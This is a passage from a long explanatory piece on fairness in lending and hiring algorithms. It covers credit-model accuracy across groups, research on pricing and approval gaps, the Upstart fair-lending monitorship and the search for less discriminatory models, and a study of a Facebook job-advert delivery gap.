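Approval rates rose for every group and most for Black applicants, so the gap between White and Black applicants narrowed from 12.6 points to 11.8. The price gap between them widened from 0.105 points to 0.150, partly because newly approved borrowers pay rates well above the average. But among people whom lenders would approve under both models, the average rate also fell slightly for White and Asian borrowers and rose slightly for Black and Hispanic ones.

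These average changes are small. An increase of 0.038 percentage points costs the average Black borrower about $76 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Individual borrowers can gain or lose far more, and rates became more spread out within every group, most of all among Black borrowers.

Nobody in this simulation is prejudiced, and competition keeps lenders from profiting from the wider price gap, so the conflict is between accurate pricing and equal pricing. A regulator concerned with access to credit would welcome the random forest, while one concerned with equal prices might object to it. The result is based on loans that lenders approved in the years after the financial crisis, and it could change with other applicants or a weaker economy.

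The lender in the study was hypothetical, but real lenders were already using machine learning. According to *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), online lenders relied heavily on it, while banks were only beginning to use it for credit decisions.

### Interest rates for borrowers of equal risk

Lenders in the simulation could charge only for risk, but real lenders can sometimes charge more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared borrowers who posed equal risk and found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimated that this costs minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

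The study covered mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored enterprises, turn into securities for investors and guarantee against default. It also covered mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. In both cases, someone other than the lender carries most of the risk of default, so the lender cannot easily justify a higher rate by citing that risk.

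For loans that went to the government-sponsored enterprises, the gaps were about the same at traditional lenders and at online lenders, where loan officers have less contact with applicants. The gaps were smaller at online lenders for FHA loans made in 2009–2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018–2019. Moving applications online therefore helped some borrowers but did not reliably remove the gap, which suggests that prejudice among loan officers was not the whole explanation.

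Poor data is unlikely to explain the gaps when the borrowers pose equal risk. The findings fit the earlier example of a borrower who accepts a 9% loan without comparing offers. A lender can earn more from such borrowers whether an officer or a pricing model identifies them. If lenders did this, their pursuit of profit conflicted directly with a regulator's aims. But the evidence is indirect, since officers at one lender and software at another could produce similar gaps for different reasons.

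Bartlett and colleagues applied the rule that lenders may justify a disparity in rates only by differences in creditworthiness. That rule depends on disparate-impact doctrine, which the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act, a separate statute, also prohibits discrimination in mortgage lending.

### Thin credit files

Some disparities would remain even if every lender priced only for risk and nobody was prejudiced, because credit scores are less accurate for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this difference in accuracy for VantageScore 3.0, then a widely used score. They combined credit records for 50 million people from the credit bureau TransUnion with property records and a marketing database that let them compare social groups.

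Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how rejected applicants handled their other debts, such as car loans. This was a reasonable substitute because, among approved borrowers, defaults on other debts closely tracked defaults on mortgages.

VantageScore was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Accuracy here means the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. It would be 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one.

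A developer could be at fault for a gap in accuracy between groups if it fitted one model to everybody and that model suited the majority best. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training a separate model for each group, and by giving disadvantaged groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of variables. Differences in the credit files explained about half of the gap. Disadvantaged applicants' files showed fewer loans, shorter histories, fewer types of account and different histories of past default. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report defaults differently across groups, or that default may be harder to predict for some groups.

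They also estimated how much this noise affects approvals, which required knowing how applicants close to the cut-off would perform. To find out, they used bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators examine whether banks serve the whole of their local communities, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The additional borrowers are people whom the bank would normally have refused. The more their default rate exceeds that of the bank's average borrower, the more informative the bank's screening is.

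Blattner and Nelson estimated that the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would correct inefficient rejections, in which lenders had turned down loans worth making. The estimate excludes interest rates, so it does not show what the newly approved borrowers would pay.

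Better information would serve both the lender and the regulator here, as it did in the earlier example of applicants with short credit records, but no single lender has enough reason to produce it. A bank that makes a first loan to someone with no record bears the risk, but the repayment history goes to a credit bureau, where the bank's competitors can use it. People who cannot borrow now will have little credit history the next time they apply, so they are more likely to be excluded again.

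A regulator can do harm by measuring the wrong disparity. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that US enforcement has focused on equal outcomes, such as approval rates and loan terms, and neglected whether models are equally accurate for different groups.

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay. The lender has good records for the first group and approves 60 people, all of whom repay. It knows so little about the second group that it approves 60 at random, and 12 of them default. Both groups have an approval rate of 60%, but creditworthy applicants had a 75% chance of getting a loan in the first group and only a 60% chance in the second.

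Better data would help the second group in this example, but Caro and colleagues warn that it can increase the gap in approvals. If more detailed records revealed that many members of a group were poor risks, a lender would approve fewer of them. Caro and colleagues do not think either kind of equality should always come first, and they propose that regulators weigh one against the other.

### Automation and loans to Black-owned businesses

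Human bias is easiest to detect where lenders have no other reason to treat applicants differently. The US government nearly created such conditions in March 2020, when it set up the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses through the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their size as a share of each firm's payroll. Lenders decided only which firms to serve and in what order, and some had 100 or even 1,000 times their normal number of applications.

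In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied 4.2 million of these loans. They estimated each owner's race from name and location, which a loan officer would usually see too. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by online financial technology ("fintech") firms, which had the most automated systems, compared with 6.2% of those made by the four largest banks and 3.3% of those made by small banks.

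These shares exaggerate the effect of bias, since lenders also differed in size, location and customers. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to get their loan from a fintech lender, but only 12.1 points more likely once Howell and colleagues accounted for loan size, location and other features of the business. About 70% of the difference therefore came from the kinds of firm each lender served.

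Some small banks automated during the program by having a software company process their paperwork. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses, initially 4.4%, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate. After controlling for firm and loan characteristics, the increase was 4.3 points. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between lenders because it follows the same banks before and after they automated.

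Another good test comes from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders roughly at random. Applicants could not choose between them. Black-owned businesses were 3.9 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan from banks, but race made no difference at fintech lenders. Black-owned businesses whose applications went to banks were also 5.8 points more likely than other businesses to get no loan from any lender.

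Lenders could not lose money if a borrower defaulted, so they did not have the usual motive for statistical discrimination. Howell and colleagues also found that automation had a larger effect in places with more hostility towards Black people, which they measured in six ways, including racially biased internet searches and tests of implicit bias. Together with the Lendio results, this is good evidence that prejudice affected some decisions.

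The government had also partly created a conflict between its own objectives and those of lenders. It wanted to support struggling small businesses but paid lenders more for larger loans. A bank with too many applications could therefore earn more by serving big customers first, while Black-owned firms disproportionately needed small loans. Automation reduced the conflict by making small loans cheaper to process. In February 2021, the government changed the rules to give small and minority-owned firms explicit priority.

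The software in this study checked payrolls and processed applications. It did not predict default, so the results cannot show how a machine-learning credit model would treat the same firms. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which analyses financial documents for lenders and provided some of the data.

### Loan staff with a different objective from their employer

A lender's staff can have different aims from the lender itself, and this may harm applicants. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a British firm that makes small, high-cost loans. The firm wanted long-run profit, but it evaluated its loan examiners on a short-term measure of default.

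Suppose one applicant has a 10% chance of an early default and would bring the firm a long-run profit of £200. Another has an irregular income and a 25% chance of an early default, but would catch up, borrow again and bring a long-run profit of £500. The firm would prefer the second applicant, but an examiner worried about the next performance review would choose the first.

Dobbie and colleagues used Gary Becker's test to see whether this harmed particular groups. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, applicants who only just get a loan should be equally profitable whatever their group. If those from one group are more profitable, examiners held that group to a stricter standard.

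Average repayment rates across all borrowers would be a misleading test of whether a lender treats immigrants and native-born borrowers alike. Suppose a lender requires everyone to have at least an 86% chance of repaying. Its approved native-born borrowers all have chances between 86% and 90%, while its approved immigrants range from 86% to 98%. The immigrants will repay more often on average, even though both groups faced the same cut-off. Finding out where the cut-off was for each group requires looking only at borrowers close to it.

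Within each branch, the firm assigned first-time applicants in rotation to examiners of the same nationality, some of whom were more lenient than others. The examiners could accept or reject an application but could not change the amount or the interest rate. By comparing similar applicants who happened to be assigned to strict and lenient examiners, Dobbie and colleagues could estimate the profit on borrowers whom only the lenient examiners would accept.

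Immigrants at this margin brought the firm £570 more in long-run profit than native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Older applicants brought £347 more than younger ones. The researchers found no significant difference between women and men. The bias against immigrants and older applicants disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with short-term default, the measure on which the firm judged its examiners.

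Prejudice or mistaken stereotypes don't easily explain this, because either should have made marginal immigrants look better on both measures. Immigrants and older applicants were also more likely to default early than others with the same expected long-run profit, as the incentive explanation predicts.

Dobbie and colleagues estimated that the firm would have earned about 61% more per applicant near the cut-off, and over 21% more per applicant overall, if a machine-learning model trained to predict long-run profit had made the decisions. The model would also have removed the bias. The benefit came from the choice of target, because a model trained to predict early default would have made much the same choices as the examiners, whose decisions already closely matched a rule that minimized early default. Developers usually train credit scores to predict serious arrears within two years, so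 the same problem could arise with any lender that earns most of its profit later.

Removing this bias would serve the firm's objective, but perhaps not a regulator's. Borrowers pay for the firm's extra profit on high-cost loans. A consumer protection agency might prefer that immigrants get cheaper credit elsewhere, or think that some of these loans should not be made. Becker's test detects unequal standards but cannot show whether a loan leaves the borrower better off.

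Other incentives can lead to too much lending instead of too little. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) examines an experiment in which a large bank moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. More applicants got credit, but the higher default risk would concern a supervisor responsible for the bank's safety.

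### What closing a gap costs a lender

Meursault and colleagues estimated how much a lender would lose under one remedy, lowering the approval threshold for people in lower-income areas. They used anonymous credit records from 2000 to 2021 and counted an area as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's median.

Their hypothetical lender gains one unit when an approved borrower repays and loses four when one defaults:

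Profit = approved borrowers who repay − 4 × approved borrowers who default

This lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. The regulator wants creditworthy people to have the same chance of approval wherever they live. It also wants lenders to stay in business, so it may accept narrowing the gap rather than closing it if closing it would cost too much.

With a single threshold, the lender approved 91% of creditworthy people in better-off areas and 85% of those in lower-income areas. The model did not use location, but it predicted repayment less accurately in the lower-income areas, much as Blattner and Nelson had found for mortgage applicants. Meursault and colleagues then kept the threshold for better-off areas and lowered the one for lower-income areas until the two approval rates matched.

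With a machine-learning model, this cost the lender about 0.6% of its simulated profit. A small loss is plausible because applicants just below a profit-maximizing threshold nearly break even. Lending to someone with a 78% chance of repaying loses this lender an average of only 0.1 units. The loss grows as the threshold falls, so a regulator could close part of the gap at a lower cost to the lender.

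The lower threshold had a larger effect on the people in those areas. The share who were creditworthy and approved rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who were approved and would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%, or roughly five additional good loans for each additional bad one. By the profit formula, that ratio should slightly increase the lender's profit, but the reported result is a cost of 0.6%. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the cost is small than of its exact size.

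The additional defaults matter for borrowers as well. Someone who takes a loan and defaults may find it harder to borrow in future, and might have been better off if the lender had refused. Bank supervisors would also want to know whether the losses would stay manageable in a recession.

Meursault and colleagues suggest that lenders could introduce separate thresholds at the same time as a better model. On a scale where the maximum profit is 1,000, the older logistic model with one threshold earned a little under 990 and had an approval gap of 7 percentage points. The machine-learning model with separate thresholds earned just under 995 and had no gap, so making both changes together would raise a lender's profit.

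Whether this improvement costs the lender anything depends on the baseline. The lender earns about 5 units more than it did with the old model, but about 5 less than it would with the new model and a single threshold. A lender that planned to upgrade anyway would see the fairness rule as a cost, while a regulator could point out that the lender still earns more than before.

The figures also come from a simulation for a generic loan, using the combined records of many lenders. Meursault and colleagues assumed that people would repay this loan if they repaid their existing debts, and they caution that an individual lender might face a different trade-off. The cost would vary by loan type, because a lender may need as many as six good prime credit card accounts to make up for one bad one, but only about three in subprime lending.

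US law may not allow lenders to set thresholds by neighbourhood income. Neighbourhood income is not a protected characteristic, but it can correlate with race, so a lender that used it this way might face a discrimination claim. Meursault and colleagues suggest one possible way to do this legally, through the special purpose credit programs that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits for people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit. Federal agencies encouraged lenders to set up such programs in 2022, three years before the agencies began to retreat from disparate impact.

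## The dispute over less discriminatory credit models

A lender that cannot safely set separate thresholds for different neighbourhoods can look for a different model, and the last step of the disparate-impact test has given US lenders a reason to do so. The hard part is deciding how well the other model has to perform. Upstart, which develops AI credit models for banks, spent more than three years under an independent monitor and never agreed with the monitor on this point.

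### Equal accuracy, different approval gaps

Models that are equally accurate overall can make different predictions about particular people and groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine what it means for discrimination law in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 people in each group would repay. The lender can choose between two models:

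| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 76 | 64 | 72 | 68 |
| Approved and would default | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 68% | 79% | 73% |

Each model approves 140 people who would repay and 12 who would default, so the lender earns the same from either. But the gap in approval rates between men and women is 16 percentage points under model A and 6 under model B. Model A rejects 16 creditworthy women and 4 creditworthy men, while model B rejects 12 women and 8 men.

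Such differences can come from choices that developers barely notice. A random forest's predictions, for instance, depend partly on the random seed used to train it. If two variables predict repayment equally well, a developer may also happen to keep the one more closely related to sex.

Laufer and colleagues work out how good a model must be before equal approval rates would have to cost the lender something. They measure a model's usefulness as

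U = (share of creditworthy applicants approved) − λ × (share of defaulters approved)

where λ reflects how costly defaults are. A perfect model scores 1. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, a model with equal approval rates can match any score up to

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of applicants who would and would not repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates.

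Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 85 would repay in the first and 75 in the second. With the earlier gain of 10 on a repaid loan and loss of 60 on a default, λ is 1.5. A perfect model earns 1,600 and produces a 10-point gap in approval rates. The cheapest way to close the gap is to refuse ten creditworthy people in the first group, which lowers the profit to 1,500. U* is therefore 0.9375, and only a lender that already earns more than 93.75% of the maximum profit would have to give up some profit to close the gap.

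Real credit models are much less accurate than that. A lender therefore cannot plausibly argue that differences in repayment rates make every fairer model less profitable. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows who will repay, so it does not help the lender find a fairer model that is at least as profitable.

### How a search runs

Searches differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

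1. The developer records the baseline model's accuracy and its disparities between groups.
2. It decides which disparity to reduce and how much accuracy, if any, it will give up.
3. It trains alternatives by removing variables, changing the model's settings or adding a penalty for disparity.
4. It discards alternatives that perform too poorly or create a new disparity for another group, and picks the fairest of the rest.
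5. It checks that model on records that played no part in the search.

The traditional method in step 3 is to remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. FinRegLab, a US research organization, tested this approach alongside newer ones and reported in 2023 that dropping the variables that drove disparities reduced accuracy substantially but shrank the disparities little. Automated methods gave better results. A variable that contributes a lot to a disparity is often also a strong predictor of default, and the remaining variables may carry much of the same information about group membership.

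Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a more thorough method in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. It looks for the linear model with the smallest disparity among those that neither refuse a larger share of creditworthy applicants than the baseline nor approve a larger share of defaulters. If every loan is the same size, such a model earns the lender at least as much as the baseline.

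Most fairness software replaces these error counts with approximations that are faster to compute. Gillis and colleagues count the actual errors, which takes longer but lets the software prove, in some cases, that no better linear model exists for those records. A lender could use such a proof to defend its model, although a non-linear model or one with different variables might still be fairer.

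The researchers ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of baseline model and three sets of lending conditions. They measured disparity as the gap between two groups in the share of creditworthy applicants refused. All 18 audits found a fairer alternative, and in 14 the software proved that it had found the best one. In one audit of home-equity credit data, the gap between people with thin and fuller credit files fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3.

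On separate test records, the alternative was still fairer in 15 of the 18 audits, but in 16 audits at least one of its two error rates was higher than the baseline's. The difference was small in the home-equity example, where the alternative refused 52.1% of creditworthy applicants, compared with the baseline's 51.2%, and approved 12.6% of defaulters, compared with 11.6%. It was much larger in one audit of a German dataset with only 1,000 records, where the alternative approved 62.3% of defaulters and the baseline 34.4%. The audits are good evidence that fairer models are easy to find, but weaker evidence that using them on new applicants would cost a lender nothing.

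### Why past data can mislead

A model can look fair and accurate because it has in effect memorized the records used to test it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as no two applicants are identical, some decision rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. One such rule approves exactly the people who repaid in the first dataset and approves everyone in the second. This rule would be useless to a lender but would pass any test that relied only on those two datasets.

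Developers guard against this by holding back some records. Once a dispute reaches court, both sides may have seen all the data, and nobody knows whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts need to ask how an alternative model can reasonably be expected to perform in future. They would be more suspicious of a claimant's very complex model than of a simple one with the same results.

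A model may also prove less discriminatory only in hindsight. Suppose a lender arbitrarily picks one of two models that look equally fair and accurate. A year later, records of the actual applicants show that the other model would have produced a smaller gap. A claimant could present that model as a less discriminatory alternative, although the lender could not have known this when it chose. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a court deciding whether the lender did wrong should use the data available at the time, while a court deciding what the lender should do next might also use data collected since.

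They also tested a simple search. They trained 10,000 models of each type on slightly different samples of the same records and drew up to 100 at random. From these, they picked the model with the smallest gap on a second set of records and checked it on a third. On US income data, the random forest picked this way had a gap about 1 percentage point smaller than the average model's and was slightly more useful to the firm. With logistic regression, the gap was 1.7 points smaller, but the model was less useful. On the small German dataset, the search produced no statistically significant improvement.

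Even when the search worked, it often missed the fairest model. The random forest that looked fairest on the second set of records was also fairest on the third only 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues warn against treating such a rejection as proof of wrongdoing.

Finding the least discriminatory model can also require an impractical amount of computing. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also prove that a developer with full information about the applicants can quickly get as close to the best answer as it likes, so the difficulty of finding the best model is a poor reason not to search for a less discriminatory one.

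### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's model uses information about applicants, including their education, to estimate the chance that they will default or repay early. Banks use it to approve and price loans, which they and other investors fund. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that Upstart charged people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this.

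That December, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, Upstart and the advocacy group appointed a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. The firm's fourth and final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), describes the history of the arrangement. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students counted, on average, the same as others.

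The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), gives the detailed test results. The monitor first checked whether any variable was a close stand-in for a protected characteristic, and found none that was likely to act as one for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor had no evidence that this was the main reason they helped to predict repayment. The test covered variables one at a time, so it could have missed stand-ins that the model created by combining variables.

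The monitor, Relman Colfax, then compared groups' approval rates using the same kind of ratio as the EEOC's 80% guideline for hiring, but with a stricter threshold. It searched for alternative models whenever the ratio was below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022, although the public reports omit the exact figures. Price differences were too small to trigger a search. The monitor stressed that the approval gap did not by itself show a violation and that it often saw such gaps in other lenders' models.

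To find alternatives, the monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusted the model's settings. It judged each candidate by Upstart's own measure of error, which covers both default and early repayment because both affect what investors earn. The public report expresses this measure only in points, with more points meaning a less accurate model. Two candidates stood out:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
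|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan that a borrower accepts, so its direct income would have risen under both models. Its banks and investors would have expected to earn less, and Upstart needs their money. So a developer can have its own reasons to prefer a fairer model and still reject it because of what its customers want.

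The monitor thought that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative but advised against Model 4, because its increase in error was more than the monitor would accept. Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor did not ask it to adopt Model 2. Instead, the monitor asked Upstart to apply the same method to later versions, including the rule for how much error to accept. Upstart rejected that rule but adopted nearly all of the other recommendations.

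### The impasse over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to compare two models' errors. Upstart estimates a model's accuracy by dividing its loan records into equal parts, training the model on all but one part and testing it on the one left out, then repeating this until it has tested on every part. The results vary from part to part, so the average is uncertain. For Upstart's model, the monitor put this uncertainty at 10 points on either side of the average, a range that would contain the average about 68% of the time if the exercise were repeated with new records. The monitor would accept any fairer model whose average error fell within that range. Upstart instead tested both models on the same parts and looked at the difference between the models' results.

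An invented example shows how the two methods can give opposite answers:

| Part used for testing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of baseline model | 480 | 500 | 490 | 520 | 510 | 500 |
| Error of alternative | 484 | 507 | 494 | 525 | 515 | 505 |

The baseline's average is uncertain by about 7 points, which gives a range of 493 to 507. The alternative's average of 505 falls within that range, so the monitor would accept the alternative. But the alternative does worse on every part, by 4 to 7 points, so Upstart would conclude that it really is less accurate and reject it.

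Upstart has the better argument about whether one model is more accurate than the other. Some parts of the data are harder for both models to predict, and comparing the models part by part removes that noise. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing a developer does. Relman Colfax calculated that the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5 with the 15 or more parts that Upstart normally used. An investor's loss from a given error would stay the same, however. Model 2 was also just inside the narrower range.

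A real difference in accuracy may still be too small to matter, and with enough data Upstart's test would detect even a trivial one. The monitor pointed out that Upstart already lends with a model whose accuracy varies by more than the difference in dispute. Some lenders let a model's performance decline by 5% before they rebuild it, and the monitor thought it would be hard for such a lender to reject a fairer model over a smaller decline.

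The monitor supported its view with two tests. In one, it trained two models on older loans and compared them on loans from early 2019. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the earlier period but only 0.4 points worse on the 2019 loans, and it did better on two of the five parts. However, the monitor had used later data to decide which variables the fairer model should leave out, which weakens this evidence. In the other test, which measured only default, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as Upstart's own model did. That reduces the concern that Model 2 would have approved loans to people who could not repay, but investors also care about early repayment.

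Upstart could cite the estimated 3.6% fall in its partners' expected profit under Model 2. That estimate assumes that the existing model's predictions are correct, so it counts against Model 2 wherever the two disagree. The monitor had evidence that both models overestimated defaults. If so, some of the applicants Upstart refused would have been profitable customers. Nobody had data on how those applicants would have repaid, so neither side could establish how Model 2 would have affected profit.

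The law did not settle the matter either. Under the official commentary on Regulation B at the time, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. The monitor thought a court might well accept Model 2 under that wording but conceded that a court could instead require equal accuracy. According to Gillis and colleagues, courts have rarely reached this stage of a lending case.

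Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) that bank regulators had given no sign that they would accept less accurate predictions of default. Stephen Hayes, who led Relman Colfax's work on the monitorship, answered that models can be far off on new populations. He said a lender is "probably kidding" itself if it thinks half a percentage point on a performance measure separates profit from loss.

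The monitor worried more about incentives. Developers tune the baseline model to score as well as possible on their chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score a little lower, and a lender that requires alternatives to match the baseline's score can run elaborate tests for years without changing its model.

### Upstart's own alternatives

Upstart said it had a better way to make its model fairer. Its paper *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* reports that removing variables had reduced accuracy without meaningfully improving fairness, and that adjusting the model's settings had helped slightly but was too slow and costly for regular use. The monitor had relied on these two techniques.

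In adversarial debiasing, one model predicts risk while a second, the adversary, uses those predictions to predict which group a borrower belongs to. Training adjusts the first model until the adversary does little better than chance. Upstart first trains its main model purely for accuracy and then trains a separate model to adjust the results. Upstart says this brings significant gains in fairness for a minimal loss of accuracy, which suggests it will accept some loss, but it gives no figures. The monitor did not check the method.

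Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use the new method mainly when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally rely on a more traditional search. The monitor recommended using the new method for any ratio below 0.90, if it worked as well as Upstart said.

Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit program, which would have offered lower rates to disadvantaged applicants based on where they lived. Each partner bank could have chosen whether to join. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse the program, but took no view on its merits.

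When the monitorship ended in March 2024, Hoopes said in a joint announcement published by Upstart (2024) that the company's own measures met the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Upstart has also said that its AI approves 116% more Black applicants than a more traditional model, at interest rates 36% lower. Even if that is right, it does not address the monitor's finding, because a model can be much fairer than the one it replaced and still produce a gap that another available model would reduce.

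### What other lenders test and adopt

Upstart's reluctance to give up accuracy appears to be common. Many participants in interviews by Black and colleagues said their firms would accept almost no loss of performance in return for a smaller disparity. One described developers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, when their own model scored 0.50. A former regulator had seen several companies that allowed no loss at all.

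Interviewees also noticed the inconsistency that Relman Colfax had criticized. One asked why a lender that let its model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. Another participant called the question of how much loss to accept "the source of half of my misery in life". Staff responsible for the model's performance usually negotiated the acceptable loss with staff responsible for fair lending.

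Lenders generally reserved the most thorough tests for models that approve or price loans, but they disagreed about what counted as a problem. Some compared approval rates between groups. One compared the model's predicted default rates with each group's past rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the historical differences. A lawyer at another lender said the bank often ran no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change.

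Search methods varied just as much. Most participants described removing one variable at a time, though several thought this no longer worked for complex models. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

Fear of disparate treatment claims held some firms back. Many lenders did not let the people who built models see data on race or the results of fairness tests. One engineer said that when a model failed a test, its developers would be told only that they had to change it, not what was wrong. Another lender gave developers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could use it, in case repeated use revealed too much about applicants' race.

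According to one lawyer, regulators' examinations drove lenders' searches for alternatives, as they did fair-lending work in general. An engineer said that lenders tested mostly for discrimination by race and sex, although the law protects other groups, because they believed that satisfied regulators. Some firms also cared more about documenting a search than about finding a better model. Examinations thus gave lenders a stronger reason to look for alternatives than to adopt them.

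The interviews cannot show how common any of these practices are. The sample left out smaller lenders and came largely from the researchers' professional networks and referrals, and most of the more than 100 people they contacted did not take part. People who agree to discuss fairness testing may work at firms that take it more seriously than most. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules.

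### Examiners and state officials

Examiners have also searched for alternatives themselves. The CFPB's January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* described a review of credit card lenders' scoring models, in which examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately poor results in both approvals and pricing, and that the models were partly responsible. The examiners then used freely available debiasing software to build alternative models that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the lenders' own. The agency directed the lenders to test their models and look for less discriminatory alternatives.

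These findings suggest the lenders had missed improvements that were fairly easy to find. But the CFPB did not name the lenders or publish the models' results, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy the alternatives lost or whether they would have stayed fairer with new applicants.

States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. As in the earlier complaint about Upstart, an applicant's prospects depended partly on how other students from the same college had fared. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and introduce regular fair-lending tests, so no court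 ruled on whether its use of the default rate was lawful.

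## Hiring algorithms: what they optimise and whom they select

Employers are not routinely inspected as banks are, so most evidence about hiring algorithms comes from outsiders. Researchers and campaign groups have bought job adverts to see who receives them, and one research team obtained a large company's recruitment records.

Several algorithms help determine who gets an interview, and each usually has a different objective. An advertising platform selects which users see the vacancy, and it makes money by auctioning their attention. Screening software scores résumés by their similarity to those of people the employer chose before, or by predicting how well each applicant would perform. It then ranks the applicants to save recruiters time.

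Recruiters have little time for each applicant. The company that Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied in *Hiring as Exploration* receives about 200 applications for each opening, and its recruiters reject 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, and a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the US, UK and Germany used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Algorithms rarely make the final choice, but an applicant they rank 60th out of 200 will probably never meet the person who makes it.

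### A science-careers advert that fewer women saw

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They asked Facebook to show it to men and women over 18. The website offered at most 20 cents per click, and raised its offer in 29 countries where the advert was reaching too few people.

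| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Clicks per 1,000 views, men | Clicks per 1,000 views, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 747,000 | 650,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 25–34 | 663,000 | 496,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 35–44 | 412,000 | 284,000 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 308,000 | 225,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 210,000 | 176,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 65+ | 192,000 | 153,000 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Men saw the advert more often than women at every age, and 45% more often between 35 and 44. Neither click rates nor time on Facebook explains the gap, because women were more likely to click on the advert and use Facebook at least as much as men. The gap was not significantly smaller in countries where women have better access to education and work, though one might expect it to be if the software were reproducing local prejudice.

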